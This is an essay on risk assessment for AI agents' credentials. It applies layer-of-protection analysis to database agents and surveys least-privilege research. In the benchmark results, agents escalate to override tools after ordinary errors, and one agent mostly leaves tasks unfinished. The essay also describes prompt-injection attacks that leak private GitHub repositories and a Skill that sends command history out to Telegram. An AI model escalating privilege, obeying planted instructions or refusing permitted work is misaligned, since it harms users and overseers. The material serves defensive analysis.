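The error is far larger if the register lists only tables that the company lost for good. A hundred agents would lose about one table a year, or 0.01 per agent. That figure already includes the effects of the credential, the reviewer and the backup. Applying all three reductions again gives about 0.00001 losses per agent a year, which is roughly 900 times too low.

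Chambers and colleagues met this problem when reviewing a study of an ethanol tank. The study took a failure rate of 0.1 a year for the tank's level instrument and multiplied it by 0.1, the chance that an operator fails to notice the fault. The reviewers could not tell whether the published failure rate was already limited to undetected faults.

They also thought the study's starting frequencies were too low overall, because it split each event into several tasks and multiplied their probabilities as if they were independent. Its four causes add up to one potential overfill in about 60,000 transfers. Another company, which received petrol by rail and pipeline, used a total equivalent to about one in sixteen. The sites differ, but part of the gap comes from what each company counted. The petrol study counted mistakes such as miscalculating the space left in a tank, while the ethanol study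 had already multiplied the likelihood of many mistakes by the chance that a later check would miss them.

If someone recorded which credentials the old agents could reach and how well the restriction worked, the database company can undo the reduction by dividing 1.09 by 0.109, which recovers the ten attempts a year. Without that record, the analyst should use 1.09 as a rate of permitted calls, claim no further credit for scope, and apply the figure only to agents with similar credentials. For a new agent with an administrator's login, 1.09 would understate the rate by a factor of about nine.

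Pooling data from several teams makes the question harder to avoid. Bridges and colleagues quote a CCPS guide to equipment reliability data that recommends enlarging a small sample with another group of the same equipment, if that group operates "under the identical circumstances". For agents, those circumstances include the credentials they can reach, so an average over fifty read-only agents and fifty with administrator access doesn't describe either group.

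### One access policy behind two controls

Large companies often keep their access rules in one central policy. The service that issues tokens reads this policy to set each token's scope. A gateway, a program that every call passes through on its way to the database, reads the same policy to decide whether to forward the call. In a LOPA worksheet these look like two safeguards, "token scope" and "gateway limit".

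Suppose the token-issuing service and the gateway each have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01. Multiplying the two gives a 0.0001 chance that both let a harmful call through. But if an administrator writes a rule that mistakenly lets the agent delete customer data, the issuing service will put that permission in the token and the gateway will accept it, even though both controls are working as designed. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several safeguards.

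Let *c* be the chance that the policy wrongly allows the call, and let *q₁* and *q₂* be the chances that each control fails through a fault of its own. If those separate faults are independent, then

*P(both fail) = c + (1 − c) × q₁ × q₂*

If the policy accounts for 0.008 of each control's PFD and its own software for the other 0.002, the result is

*0.008 + 0.992 × 0.002 × 0.002 ≈ 0.008*

The true chance that both fail is eighty times the product of the two PFDs. The gateway still catches calls that get through because of a fault in the token, but it reduces the failure probability only from 0.01 to 0.008. The worksheet should show one layer, with a PFD of about 0.01.

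In the running example, mistakenly using 0.0001 instead of 0.008 for *e* lowers the estimate only from 1.07 permitted calls a year to 1.00, because most permitted calls happen while the agent can reach a write credential. If the company stops issuing write credentials altogether, the correct figure is 0.08 permitted calls a year and the mistaken one is 0.001. The error is therefore most serious for companies that have restricted their agents most carefully.

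A gateway could be credited with much more risk reduction if it had its own rule. Under the shared policy, when the company lets the agent write to the database for an approved change, the gateway permits the change too. Suppose instead that another team maintains a separate gateway rule that no agent may ever delete the customer table, whatever credential it holds. That rule applies to all ten attempts. With an independent PFD of 0.01, it would reduce the 1.09 permitted calls a year to about 0.011.

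Separate rules are not enough if one administrator's account can change both. Tantawy and colleagues derive the chance that an attacker defeats two connected systems. If the attacker can move from one to the other in a single direction, their formula reduces to

*P(attacker defeats both) = a × (b + s − b × s)*

Here *a* is the chance of taking over the system at the start of the link, *b* is the chance of taking over the other system directly, and *s* is the chance of reaching that other system through the link. With invented values of *a* = 0.01 for the issuing service, *b* = 0.01 for the gateway and *s* = 0.3 for a shared administrator's account, the result is about 0.003. Multiplying *a* by *b* would give 0.0001, which is about thirty times too low.

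Fuel companies made similar mistakes with equipment. Chambers and colleagues report that many of the studies failed to show that the layers were independent, and that the same level sensor or controller often seemed to serve more than one layer. At one site, the study assumed that the automatic tank gauge would fail 0.5 times a year and start an overfill. It then credited the gauge's own alarm with a PFD of 0.3. A gauge that has failed is unlikely to raise its alarm, so the reviewers could not see how the credit was justified.

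### Scope in both frequency and severity

A narrow credential can reduce both how often harm occurs and how bad it is. Claiming both reductions is legitimate if they are separate effects. In this example, a company has a hundred tables, and losing any one would cost $10,000. An agent makes ten harmful delete requests a year, spread evenly across the tables, and its role permits deletion in only ten tables. The example leaves out the reviewer, the backup and any failure of the role.

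One permitted call a year at $10,000 gives an expected loss of $10,000 a year. Starting from all ten attempts gives the same total, since nine cost nothing and one costs $10,000, an average of $1,000 per attempt. An analyst who instead multiplies the one permitted call by the $1,000 average gets an annual loss of only $1,000. This counts the ninety protected tables twice, once to reduce the number of calls and again to reduce the cost of each.

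In LOPA, severity usually determines the tolerable frequency. A company might accept a $10,000 loss 0.003 times a year and a $1,000 loss 0.03 times a year. If an analyst has already lowered the scenario's estimated frequency tenfold, moving it into the $1,000 category also raises the tolerable frequency tenfold.

Suppose the role also limits deletion in the ten open tables to archived records, so that a successful call costs only $100. With one such call a year, the expected loss really is $100 a year. Both reductions count because the limit on tables reduces the number of successful calls and the limit on records reduces the loss from each one. The analyst can keep the two reductions separate by estimating severity from permitted calls alone.

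Plant analysts double count in this way with conditional modifiers. According to Bridges and colleagues, a company's severity categories usually include these modifiers already, so applying them again counts them twice. The originators of LOPA avoid the problem by defining severity through the amount and condition of the material released. AIChE similarly advises that the risk limit must match how the analyst estimates the risk. If the limit is for deaths, the analyst may need to include the chance that someone is present, but a limit for leaks may already allow for it.

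The ethanol study used 0.1 for the chance that someone would be in the affected area and another 0.1 for the chance that the person would die. The reason given for the second figure was that few people worked on the site. Chambers and colleagues object that the first figure already covers this, and that the chance of death should assume that someone is there. Bridges and colleagues give 0.5 as a typical industry value for a person caught in a fire outside a protected area. With 0.5 as the chance of death, the product of the two factors is 0.05 instead of 0.01.

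Pressure to meet a target makes these errors more likely. Bridges and colleagues reviewed about 200 scenarios for a large client that could meet its risk limits only by using such factors. The client had misapplied the probability that someone is present about 90% of the time, and its time-at-risk fractions essentially every time. These are the judgements of consultants who oppose most uses of such factors, and they come from one company. Still, an analyst whose agent exceeds its risk limit by a factor of three has the same reason to enter scope in another column.

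### A reviewer tested on the wrong requests

Suppose the company estimated the reviewer's PFD by collecting 100 harmful requests as agents issued them, before any permission check, and asking the reviewer to judge them. Ninety were plain commands to delete a table, and the reviewer missed three. The other ten looked like a routine step in an approved change, and the reviewer missed seven. The reviewer missed ten of the 100 requests in total, which gives a PFD of 0.1.

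In operation, the reviewer sees a different mix. Suppose the plain commands come when the agent has only its read-only role, so the database refuses almost all of them. The disguised ones come during approved changes, when the agent has a write credential. Each year the reviewer will receive one disguised request and 0.09 plain ones:

*1 × 7/10 + 0.09 × 3/90 = 0.703 missed requests a year*

That is 0.703 misses among 1.09 requests, a PFD of about 0.65. Multiplying the 0.703 misses by the backup's PFD of 0.1 gives an estimated 0.07 losses a year, more than twenty times the limit of 0.003. In the test, 87 of the reviewer's 90 catches were requests that the credential would almost always have stopped anyway. Using the reviewer's test score of 0.1 therefore credits the reviewer with stopping requests that the credential's scope already stops.

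The error can also go the other way. If a narrow role removed the disguised requests and left the plain ones, the reviewer would do better in service than in the test.

Plants have the same problem when they use a failure rate measured under different conditions. Bridges and colleagues point out that a relief valve handling clean gas has a very different reliability from one handling acid or olefins (hydrocarbons such as ethylene). A failure rate from clean service may therefore be wrong for an acid line, even if it was measured accurately.

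The company should test the reviewer on harmful requests that a reachable credential would have allowed. One agent produces only about one such request a year, so testers would have to write most of them. If the reviewer caught all 29 requests in a test, the company could be about 95% confident that the PFD was below 0.1, because a reviewer who missed one in ten would catch all 29 only about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). This assumes that the invented requests are as hard to spot as real ones.

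The backup needs a similar test. A restoration drill after an ordinary disk failure shows that the files are readable, but not whether they would survive an agent whose write credential also reaches the backup storage.

### No credit anywhere

The opposite mistake is to leave the credential out altogether. The person who estimates the starting frequency may count every attempt, on the view that the read-only role is a safeguard. The person who lists the safeguards may omit the role, on the view that it is part of the design. The estimate is then

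*10 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 losses a year*

That is about ten times too high. To meet a limit of 0.003, the company would think it needed a further reduction of more than thirtyfold, when a fourfold one would do. It might add two layers with a PFD of 0.1 each when one would be enough.

Unneeded layers cost money and can create risks of their own. Bridges and colleagues say industry has tended to overestimate risk and buy safety systems it did not need. Unnecessary automatic systems shut plants down by mistake, and restarting a plant can itself cause accidents. Similarly, a second approval step for an agent could send reviewers so many harmless requests that they stop reading them closely.

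Leaving out the credential also gives a restricted agent the same estimated risk as an unrestricted one. An estimate of 0.1 losses a year would apply equally to an agent with a read-only role and one with an administrator's login, so a manager using it would see no change in risk from narrowing or widening the login. AIChE makes the same criticism of the assumption that every flammable leak will ignite. The assumption is simple and cautious, but it gives the same answer for leaks that are likely to ignite and leaks that are not.

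If nobody knows which credentials an agent can reach, an analyst can reasonably give no credit and set *w* to 1 until someone finds out. The analyst should note on the worksheet that this was deliberate, so that nobody later assumes the credit was counted elsewhere.

### A record for each number

Most of these mistakes come from a number that has lost its history. A rate of 1.09 a year looks the same whether it describes attempts or permitted calls. The following procedure, adapted from the plant rules, keeps the history with the number:

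1. **Name the initiating event.** Write down whether the starting frequency counts attempted or permitted harmful calls, and use the same definition throughout.
2. **Record the credentials in force.** For each number, note who measured it, when and on which agents. List every credential those agents could reach at the time, including any that someone had left on the machine. The number of attempts needs this too, because an agent may behave differently when it holds different credentials.
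3. **State which calls the number describes.** These might be all attempts, permitted calls only, or calls that the reviewer missed. They have to match the calls that the earlier factors leave. If they don't, measure again or convert the figure.
4. **List shared parts.** Beside each safeguard, write down the policy, issuing service and administrators' accounts it relies on. If two safeguards rely on the same one, treat them as a single layer or calculate the chance that they fail together.
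5. **Remove the restriction and recalculate.** Pretend that the agent always has an administrator's credential, and change every number that depended on the narrower one. In the example, the estimate should rise from 0.0109 to 0.1, a factor of about nine. If it rises a hundredfold, someone has counted the restriction twice. If it stays the same, nobody has counted it.
6. **Vary the uncertain numbers.** Check whether the decision changes when each of them is higher or lower. Chambers and colleagues found only one fuel study that had done this, and it varied a single number.

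For the database agent, the record might look like this:

| Number | Source | Credentials in force | Calls it describes | Can the analyst use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 attempts a year | Database log, including refusals | Read-only role, with a write credential during changes | All attempts | Yes, while the credentials stay the same |
| 10% with a write credential reachable | The same log, matched to the issuing service's records and a search for stray keys | The same | All attempts | Yes, if the search was thorough |
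| Restriction fails 1% of the time | Weekly tests | Read-only role only | Attempts with no write credential reachable | Yes, but only for those attempts |
| Reviewer misses 10% | Test on 100 requests | None, because the test came before any permission check | All attempts | No, because the reviewer receives only permitted calls |
| Backup fails 10% of the time | Restoration drills | Administrator's credential, held by the staff who ran the drill | Ordinary disk failures | Only if the agent's write credential cannot reach the backup |

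The company should fill in the record again whenever it changes the agent's role, its access policy or the machine the agent runs on.

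## What experiments and incidents show about narrower credentials

The database example used invented figures for how often an agent attempts a harmful call, how often it can reach a write credential and how often the restriction fails. Researchers have begun to measure related quantities in simulations. Most of their experiments limit the agent through instructions, filters or rewritten scripts without narrowing its credential, so the results are only indirect evidence about a read-only role.

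### How often agents choose the more powerful tool

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, measured how often agents use more privilege than a task needs. Their benchmark, ToolPrivBench, contains 544 simulated scenarios. Each has a task, three ordinary tools, and three tools that carry more authority, affect more records or bypass a safeguard. Any of the six can complete the task by itself, so the agent never needs a more powerful one.

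In one scenario, a user asks the agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent's ordinary tools include an adviser's enrolment form, and its powerful ones include a tool that forces the entry through without the usual checks. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, submitted the form and received an error message about a momentary outage, with advice to retry. Instead of retrying, it forced the entry and told the user it had enrolled the student "via administrative override".

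In every scenario, the first call to each ordinary tool is designed to fail for a reason unrelated to permissions, and a second call to the same tool succeeds. The powerful tools always work. The agent has five turns, and the scenario counts against it if it calls a powerful tool before trying all three ordinary ones.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rates ranged from 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9% for Qwen3-8B. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites the "six of eleven" result correctly but doesn't mention the built-in failures, so a reader could think the agents' tools all worked.

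Tool failures make a large difference. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool straight away in only 5 scenarios, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the benchmark on eight models and also ran it without failures on three small ones. Without failures, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios and Qwen3-30B-A3B in 6.1%. With failures, their rates on the benchmark's measure were 56.6% and 63.4%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 12.9% either way, and after an error it often called a tool that didn't exist.

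The benchmark's measure also misses many uses of powerful tools. An agent that tries each ordinary tool once and then switches to a powerful one does not count as over-privileged, even though a second try would have worked. Kimi K2.5 scored 18.0% on this measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3% of scenarios. Anyone citing either figure has to say which measure it comes from.

The benchmark does not test what an agent does after a permission check refuses it, because Yang and colleagues' instructions for writing scenarios rule out errors such as "Permission denied". That error matters most for a read-only role, since the refusal itself could prompt the agent to look for another login and bypass the role. The behaviour after ordinary outages is a good reason to test for this before treating the role as a safeguard independent of the agent.

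### Instructions, labels and training

Yang and colleagues tested the easiest remedy, which is to instruct the agent to prefer the tool with the fewest permissions and to retry at the same permission level before escalating. The instruction reduced over-privileged choices, but it helped less after several calls had failed.

Parkinson and colleagues compared this instruction with labels giving each tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the benchmark's rate was 63.4% with neither, 48.0% with labels, 21.3% with the instruction and 6.8% with both. With labels alone, the model tried more ordinary tools first, but the share of scenarios in which it eventually used a powerful one fell only from 87.7% to 85.5%.

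With both measures, seven of the eight models completed more scenarios without any powerful tool. Qwen3.5-397B improved the most, from 18.8% to 51.1%. In almost half the scenarios, it still either left the task unfinished or finished it with authority the task did not need.

As a control, Parkinson and colleagues replaced the privilege labels with irrelevant ones giving typical response times. The new labels did not significantly lower the benchmark's rate for any model, and they raised DeepSeek-v3.2's from 18.6% to 30.7%. Editing tool descriptions for an unrelated reason might therefore change how an agent uses its permissions, and a rate measured before the edit may no longer hold.

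General safety training was a poor substitute. Yang and colleagues tested AgentAlign, which trains agents to refuse openly harmful requests, a different skill from choosing the narrower of two acceptable tools. It cut the harmful score of Qwen2.5-7B from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%.

Training that targeted least privilege worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with almost no change in its scores on general tests. The training scenarios were new to the model, but they followed the same rule as the benchmark, in which an ordinary tool fails once and then works. Some of the gain may come from learning that rule, which real services do not follow.

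These measures all work by changing the agent's choices. In a layer of protection analysis (LOPA), they could justify a lower estimate of how often attempts occur, but they can't count as a protection layer because they don't stop an agent that ignores them.

### Tests of enforced limits

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) placed a filter between the agent and its tools. The filter holds rules about tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. For example, a rule may let the agent send Slack messages only to a user called alice. A language model writes the first rules from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A program called a solver then compares the old and new rules logically. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, while those that add any need approval.

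On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the emails, web pages and files an agent reads, attacks on a GPT-4o agent succeeded 39.9% of the time without the filter and 1.0% with it. On another benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with the filter as without it. In these runs, the software approved every added permission automatically, to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each addition, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes added permissions, so the reviewer had fairly few to check.

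A cruder defence in the same comparison removed whole tools that the task didn't seem to need. It didn't check the arguments of each call, so it stopped fewer attacks and interfered with more legitimate work.

Iyer and Suresh Babu tested their gate, which hides a risky tool until trusted evidence shows that the agent may use it. Their simulated agent obeyed every planted instruction it could. Every attack succeeded when all tools were visible, 25% succeeded with a filter that showed only the tools needed for the next step, and none succeeded with the gate. Seven real models produced the same rates with the filter and the gate. The 25% is the share of tasks (20 of 80) that offered a dangerous shortcut, so the experiment confirms that the gate hides what it should but reveals little about differences between models. The gate failed when planted text could forge the evidence of permission.

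In *SkillScope*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 68,312 published agent Skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that people download to teach an agent a new job. They found that 6,590 of them, nearly one in ten, led an agent to do more than the user's task permitted or required. They checked a sample of these by hand and confirmed about 94%.

Their software rewrites a Skill so that it performs the excessive action only when the user's task calls for it. In a test on 95 Skills, it cut excessive actions from 279 to 31, and every legitimate task still finished. The same action can be excessive in several tasks. Counted once for each task, excessive actions fell from 472 to 54. Some of the remaining failures occurred because the agent overlooked the new restriction among the Skill's other instructions, so this limit is partly procedural.

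| Work | What imposes the limit | Before | After | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parkinson and colleagues, labels and instruction | The model's own choice | 38.4% premature use of powerful tools (Qwen3.5-397B) | 2.9% | Completion fell from 96.0% to 90.4% |
| Yang and colleagues, training | The model's own choice | 64.9% premature use (Qwen3-8B) | 27.0% | General test scores almost unchanged |
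| Shi and colleagues | A filter on each call | 39.9% of attacks succeeded (AgentDojo) | 1.0% | Little change |
| Iyer and Suresh Babu | A list of callable tools | 100% of attacks succeeded (simulated agent) | 0% | None at the recommended setting |
| Wu and colleagues | Rewritten instructions and scripts | 472 cases of an excessive action in a task | 54 | Every tested task still finished |

None of the five results comes from narrowing a credential.

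### What the results can supply to a LOPA

The rates for over-privileged tools measure how often agents used them, not how often harm resulted. In the enrolment scenario, for example, the student did need to be enrolled, and the forced entry enrolled her. The result still shows that an agent will often use a powerful tool it can see. This supports counting every call that a reachable credential allows as permitted, even when the agent also has a narrower credential.

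The attack results are closer to what LOPA requires, but they are probabilities conditional on someone having planted an instruction and the agent having read it. The benchmark's design determines how often that happens, so an operator still has to find the yearly frequency elsewhere.

Suppose that 100 planted instructions a year reach an agent like the one Shi and colleagues tested. Without the filter, about 40 would succeed, and with it about one would. The filter's own failure probability is therefore not 0.01 but

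*0.010 / 0.399 ≈ 0.025*

The difference between 0.025 and 0.01 matters if the starting frequency counts only the instructions that the model obeys. If there are 40 of those a year, multiplying by 0.025 gives one successful attack a year. Multiplying by 0.01 gives 0.4, which is too low because the 1.0% already includes the model's own resistance, so that resistance is counted twice.

The ratio also varies with the model. On AgentDojo, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 6.8% of the time without the filter and 0.5% with it, a ratio of about 0.07. That is three times the ratio for GPT-4o, so the same filter looks weaker. The attacks that fool a more resistant model may also be harder for the filter to catch, as with the reviewer who received only the disguised requests. But few attacks succeeded in either case, so the difference may be chance.

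For the rewritten Skills, 54 of the 472 cases remained. That fraction, 0.114, just misses the tenfold reduction that a protection layer has to provide. The true fraction is probably higher, because the 472 cases include only those the software detected, and it missed another 35. If all 35 also remained, the total would be 89 of 507, or about 0.18.

Iyer and Suresh Babu found that none of their 240 attacks per model succeeded, but these were 80 tasks in three wordings each. Treating the tasks as the independent trials gives a 95% upper limit of about 3.7% on the success rate, which would support a PFD of 0.1 but not 0.01. The limit also applies only while the software enforces the list and nobody can forge the evidence of permission. In real use, the chance that one of those conditions fails may well make up most of the PFD.

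Attackers can also adapt to a defence, unlike the high pressure that a relief valve protects against. On ASB, most of the attacks that got past Shi and colleagues' automatic rules used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools. An attacker who knew this could imitate legitimate tools every time, so the measured 3.9% is a poor guide to attacks designed to get past the rules. These tests all used planted instructions, so they don't provide a PFD for an agent that misunderstands its user.

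### A GitHub token and a published Skill

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a reported attack on a coding agent connected to GitHub, where programmers store and share code. A malicious instruction in a public repository led the agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

In one example of the danger, a user connects the agent through a "classic" access token with GitHub's "repo" scope. The user supplies this credential deliberately, so the attacker does not have to steal one. The token lets the agent use roughly 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, on any repository the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools for that repository.

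According to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, a fine-grained token with read access to that one repository would have prevented the attack. This is convincing if the agent could reach no other credential, because the narrow token would not have given it access to the private repositories. Removing only write permission would have been a weaker fix, since the agent might still have sent the private code out through another channel, such as email.

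It is also hard to keep the token narrow. The user's next task might be to repair a failing build, which requires permission to write code, and the one after that might involve a second repository. If the user makes a new token for each task and leaves the old ones on the machine, the agent can reach all of them, and the attack would then reach the same files by a different route.

Wu and colleagues found a published Skill, "deep-work", for which the scope of a service token would not have mattered. It claims to record a user's working sessions and chart them, for example as a graph of the last seven days. Its instructions also tell the agent to collect identifiers, network settings and command history from the machine and send them, along with the report, to an outside recipient on the messaging service Telegram. They found this by analysing the Skill, not by investigating a known theft.

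A narrower database or GitHub token would not have prevented the leak, because the agent needs only its ordinary access to the machine it runs on. Preventing the leak requires limits on which files the agent can read and where it can send data. Command histories sometimes contain passwords typed by mistake, so a Skill like this could also give an attacker credentials for a later attack.

### Unfinished tasks and false refusals

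An agent can avoid misusing its authority by doing very little. In the ToolPrivBench rerun, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate of premature escalation, 1.5%, but completed only 19.9% of scenarios. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, received three errors and reported the failure, often explaining that it had deliberately not used the powerful tools. Qwen3-30B-A3B completed 99.4% of scenarios but used a powerful tool in most of them, so a comparison based only on completion rates would favor the riskier agent.

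Caution does not always make an agent less useful. The least-privilege instruction raised Claude's task completion rate to 32.0%, apparently because it also included advice to retry. But privilege labels reduced Llama-3.1-8B's completion rate from 82.0% to 45.2%, so that model appeared safer partly because it completed fewer tasks.

Enforced limits can also block necessary work. Iyer and Suresh Babu's gate has a setting that limits how much longer a route the software can take to avoid a risky tool. When the setting was too low, the software planned the shorter route through the risky tool, the gate hid that tool, and half the tasks that required special permission failed. At the recommended setting, none of those tasks failed, but the real models used about 17% more text per task because of the extra confirmation steps.

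Even when a filter rarely refuses harmless calls, most of the refusals a user sees can be mistakes, because harmless calls far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose the database agent makes 10,000 legitimate changes a year and its filter wrongly refuses 0.5% of them, or 50. If the filter also refused all ten harmful attempts, five out of six refusals would be mistakes, and the user would have good reason to expect the next one to be a mistake too.

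People respond to restrictions by allowing more. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so 93% is not the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of the users' review. But if the users approved harmful requests at the same rate, their review would stop only 7% of them. The burden of a restriction therefore belongs in a risk assessment as well as in a budget, because it affects how long the restriction will last.

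### Credentials left within reach

A read-only role limits only the calls that have to use it. Surapani and colleagues cite research showing that MCP servers often run with broad access to the machines that host them. An agent working through such a server may be able to use any key stored on the host machine.

Credentials often allow far more than anyone uses. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excess privilege in 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs that run on a repository. These figures don't measure how often excess privilege causes harm, but they suggest that a credential an agent happens to find will probably allow more than the agent's current task requires.

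The defences described above do not cover this case well. Iyer and Suresh Babu assume that the agent cannot bypass the list of tools. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa exclude credentials that nobody declared when setting up the system. Shi and colleagues' filter checks every tool call, but if a tool runs arbitrary commands, a command that uses an old key looks much like any other, so the filter needs a rule to distinguish them.

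In the database example, an administrator's key that the agent can always reach would return the estimate to the unrestricted 0.1 losses a year, even if the read-only role passed every test. This cautiously assumes that the agent uses the key whenever it would help. ToolPrivBench makes its powerful tools visible to the agent, so its results don't measure how often an agent would search for a key and use it.

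### Scopes that are too coarse

Sometimes the service does not offer a credential narrow enough for the task. GitHub's "repo" scope covers every repository the user can access, so it cannot separate the public repository in the attack from the private ones.

Even when there is a choice of scopes, there may be no narrowest one. Under the MCP specification, servers should allow for hierarchies in which a broad scope includes narrower ones, and *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) measures how much of a real catalogue of scopes such hierarchies cover. The problem arises when scopes overlap but neither contains the other. Suppose an agent has to file a receipt that arrived by email. One token lets it read all mail but send none, and another lets it read and send mail in a single folder. The first is safer if the concern is unwanted messages, and the second if it is a leak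 of old correspondence. LOPA can handle this because it assesses one scenario at a time, but "the agent has least privilege" is then not enough to justify credit in both scenarios.

MiniScope, a framework that limits an agent's permissions to those its task needs, works directly with OAuth scopes. It orders the scopes by which ones contain others and, if several options remain, chooses the one with the lowest total weight. The result can therefore depend on the weights someone assigned to the permissions.

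People do not always agree on how much privilege a tool carries. An independent rater classified 150 of the benchmark's tools as read, write or administer, and agreed with Parkinson and colleagues' labels on 82% of them. Most disagreements were over whether a tool could only write or could also administer, which is often where an operator would want to limit an agent's access. Yang and colleagues discarded scenarios in which the difference in privilege was unclear, so the published rates describe agents facing fairly clear choices, while a real set of tools will also include unclear ones.

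### Permissions that grow over time

A credential can become too broad over time even if each permission was needed when it was granted. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from keeping an agent at least privilege for as long as it is in use. For example, a user might grant the maintenance agent write access for one repair in January. In February, every call the agent makes could be a properly authorized read, but it would still have write access, so a mistake or planted instruction could lead to an unwanted write.

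Small increases can change a decision. With write credentials in reach for 2% of harmful attempts, the database agent's estimated risk was 0.003 losses a year, just within the company's limit. If a few leftover approvals raise that share to 5%, the estimate becomes

*(10 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.95 × 0.01) × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.006 losses a year*

The risk has doubled without any fault in the role, the reviewer or the backup.

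Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose "elastic" least privilege to reverse this growth. An agent would start with a small baseline of permissions and borrow others for a limited time, within bounds its owner sets. Each loan would use part of a budget that refills gradually, and the agent could see how much. Unlike the filters, this scheme would limit the credential itself, because a separate service would issue a short-lived credential with only the borrowed permissions.

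The price would rise with the power of the permission. They suggest weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. It would also rise as the agent approached a forbidden combination. One such combination is the one behind the GitHub attack: untrusted text, private data and a way to send data out or change something. If an agent's session has involved *k* of the three, the price is multiplied by

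*1 / (1 − k/3)*

This gives 1.5 for one of them and 3 for two, and the issuing service refuses the third. Returning a permission would not reset the count, because an agent that has read private data may still have it in its context.

It remains unclear how well the scheme would work in practice. The scheme also leaves one way for an agent's permissions to grow permanently, since repeated borrowing of the same permission would prompt the agent's owner to consider adding it to the baseline. Adding it may be right for the work, but any failure rate the company measured under the old baseline would then apply to an agent with narrower credentials than the one it is running.
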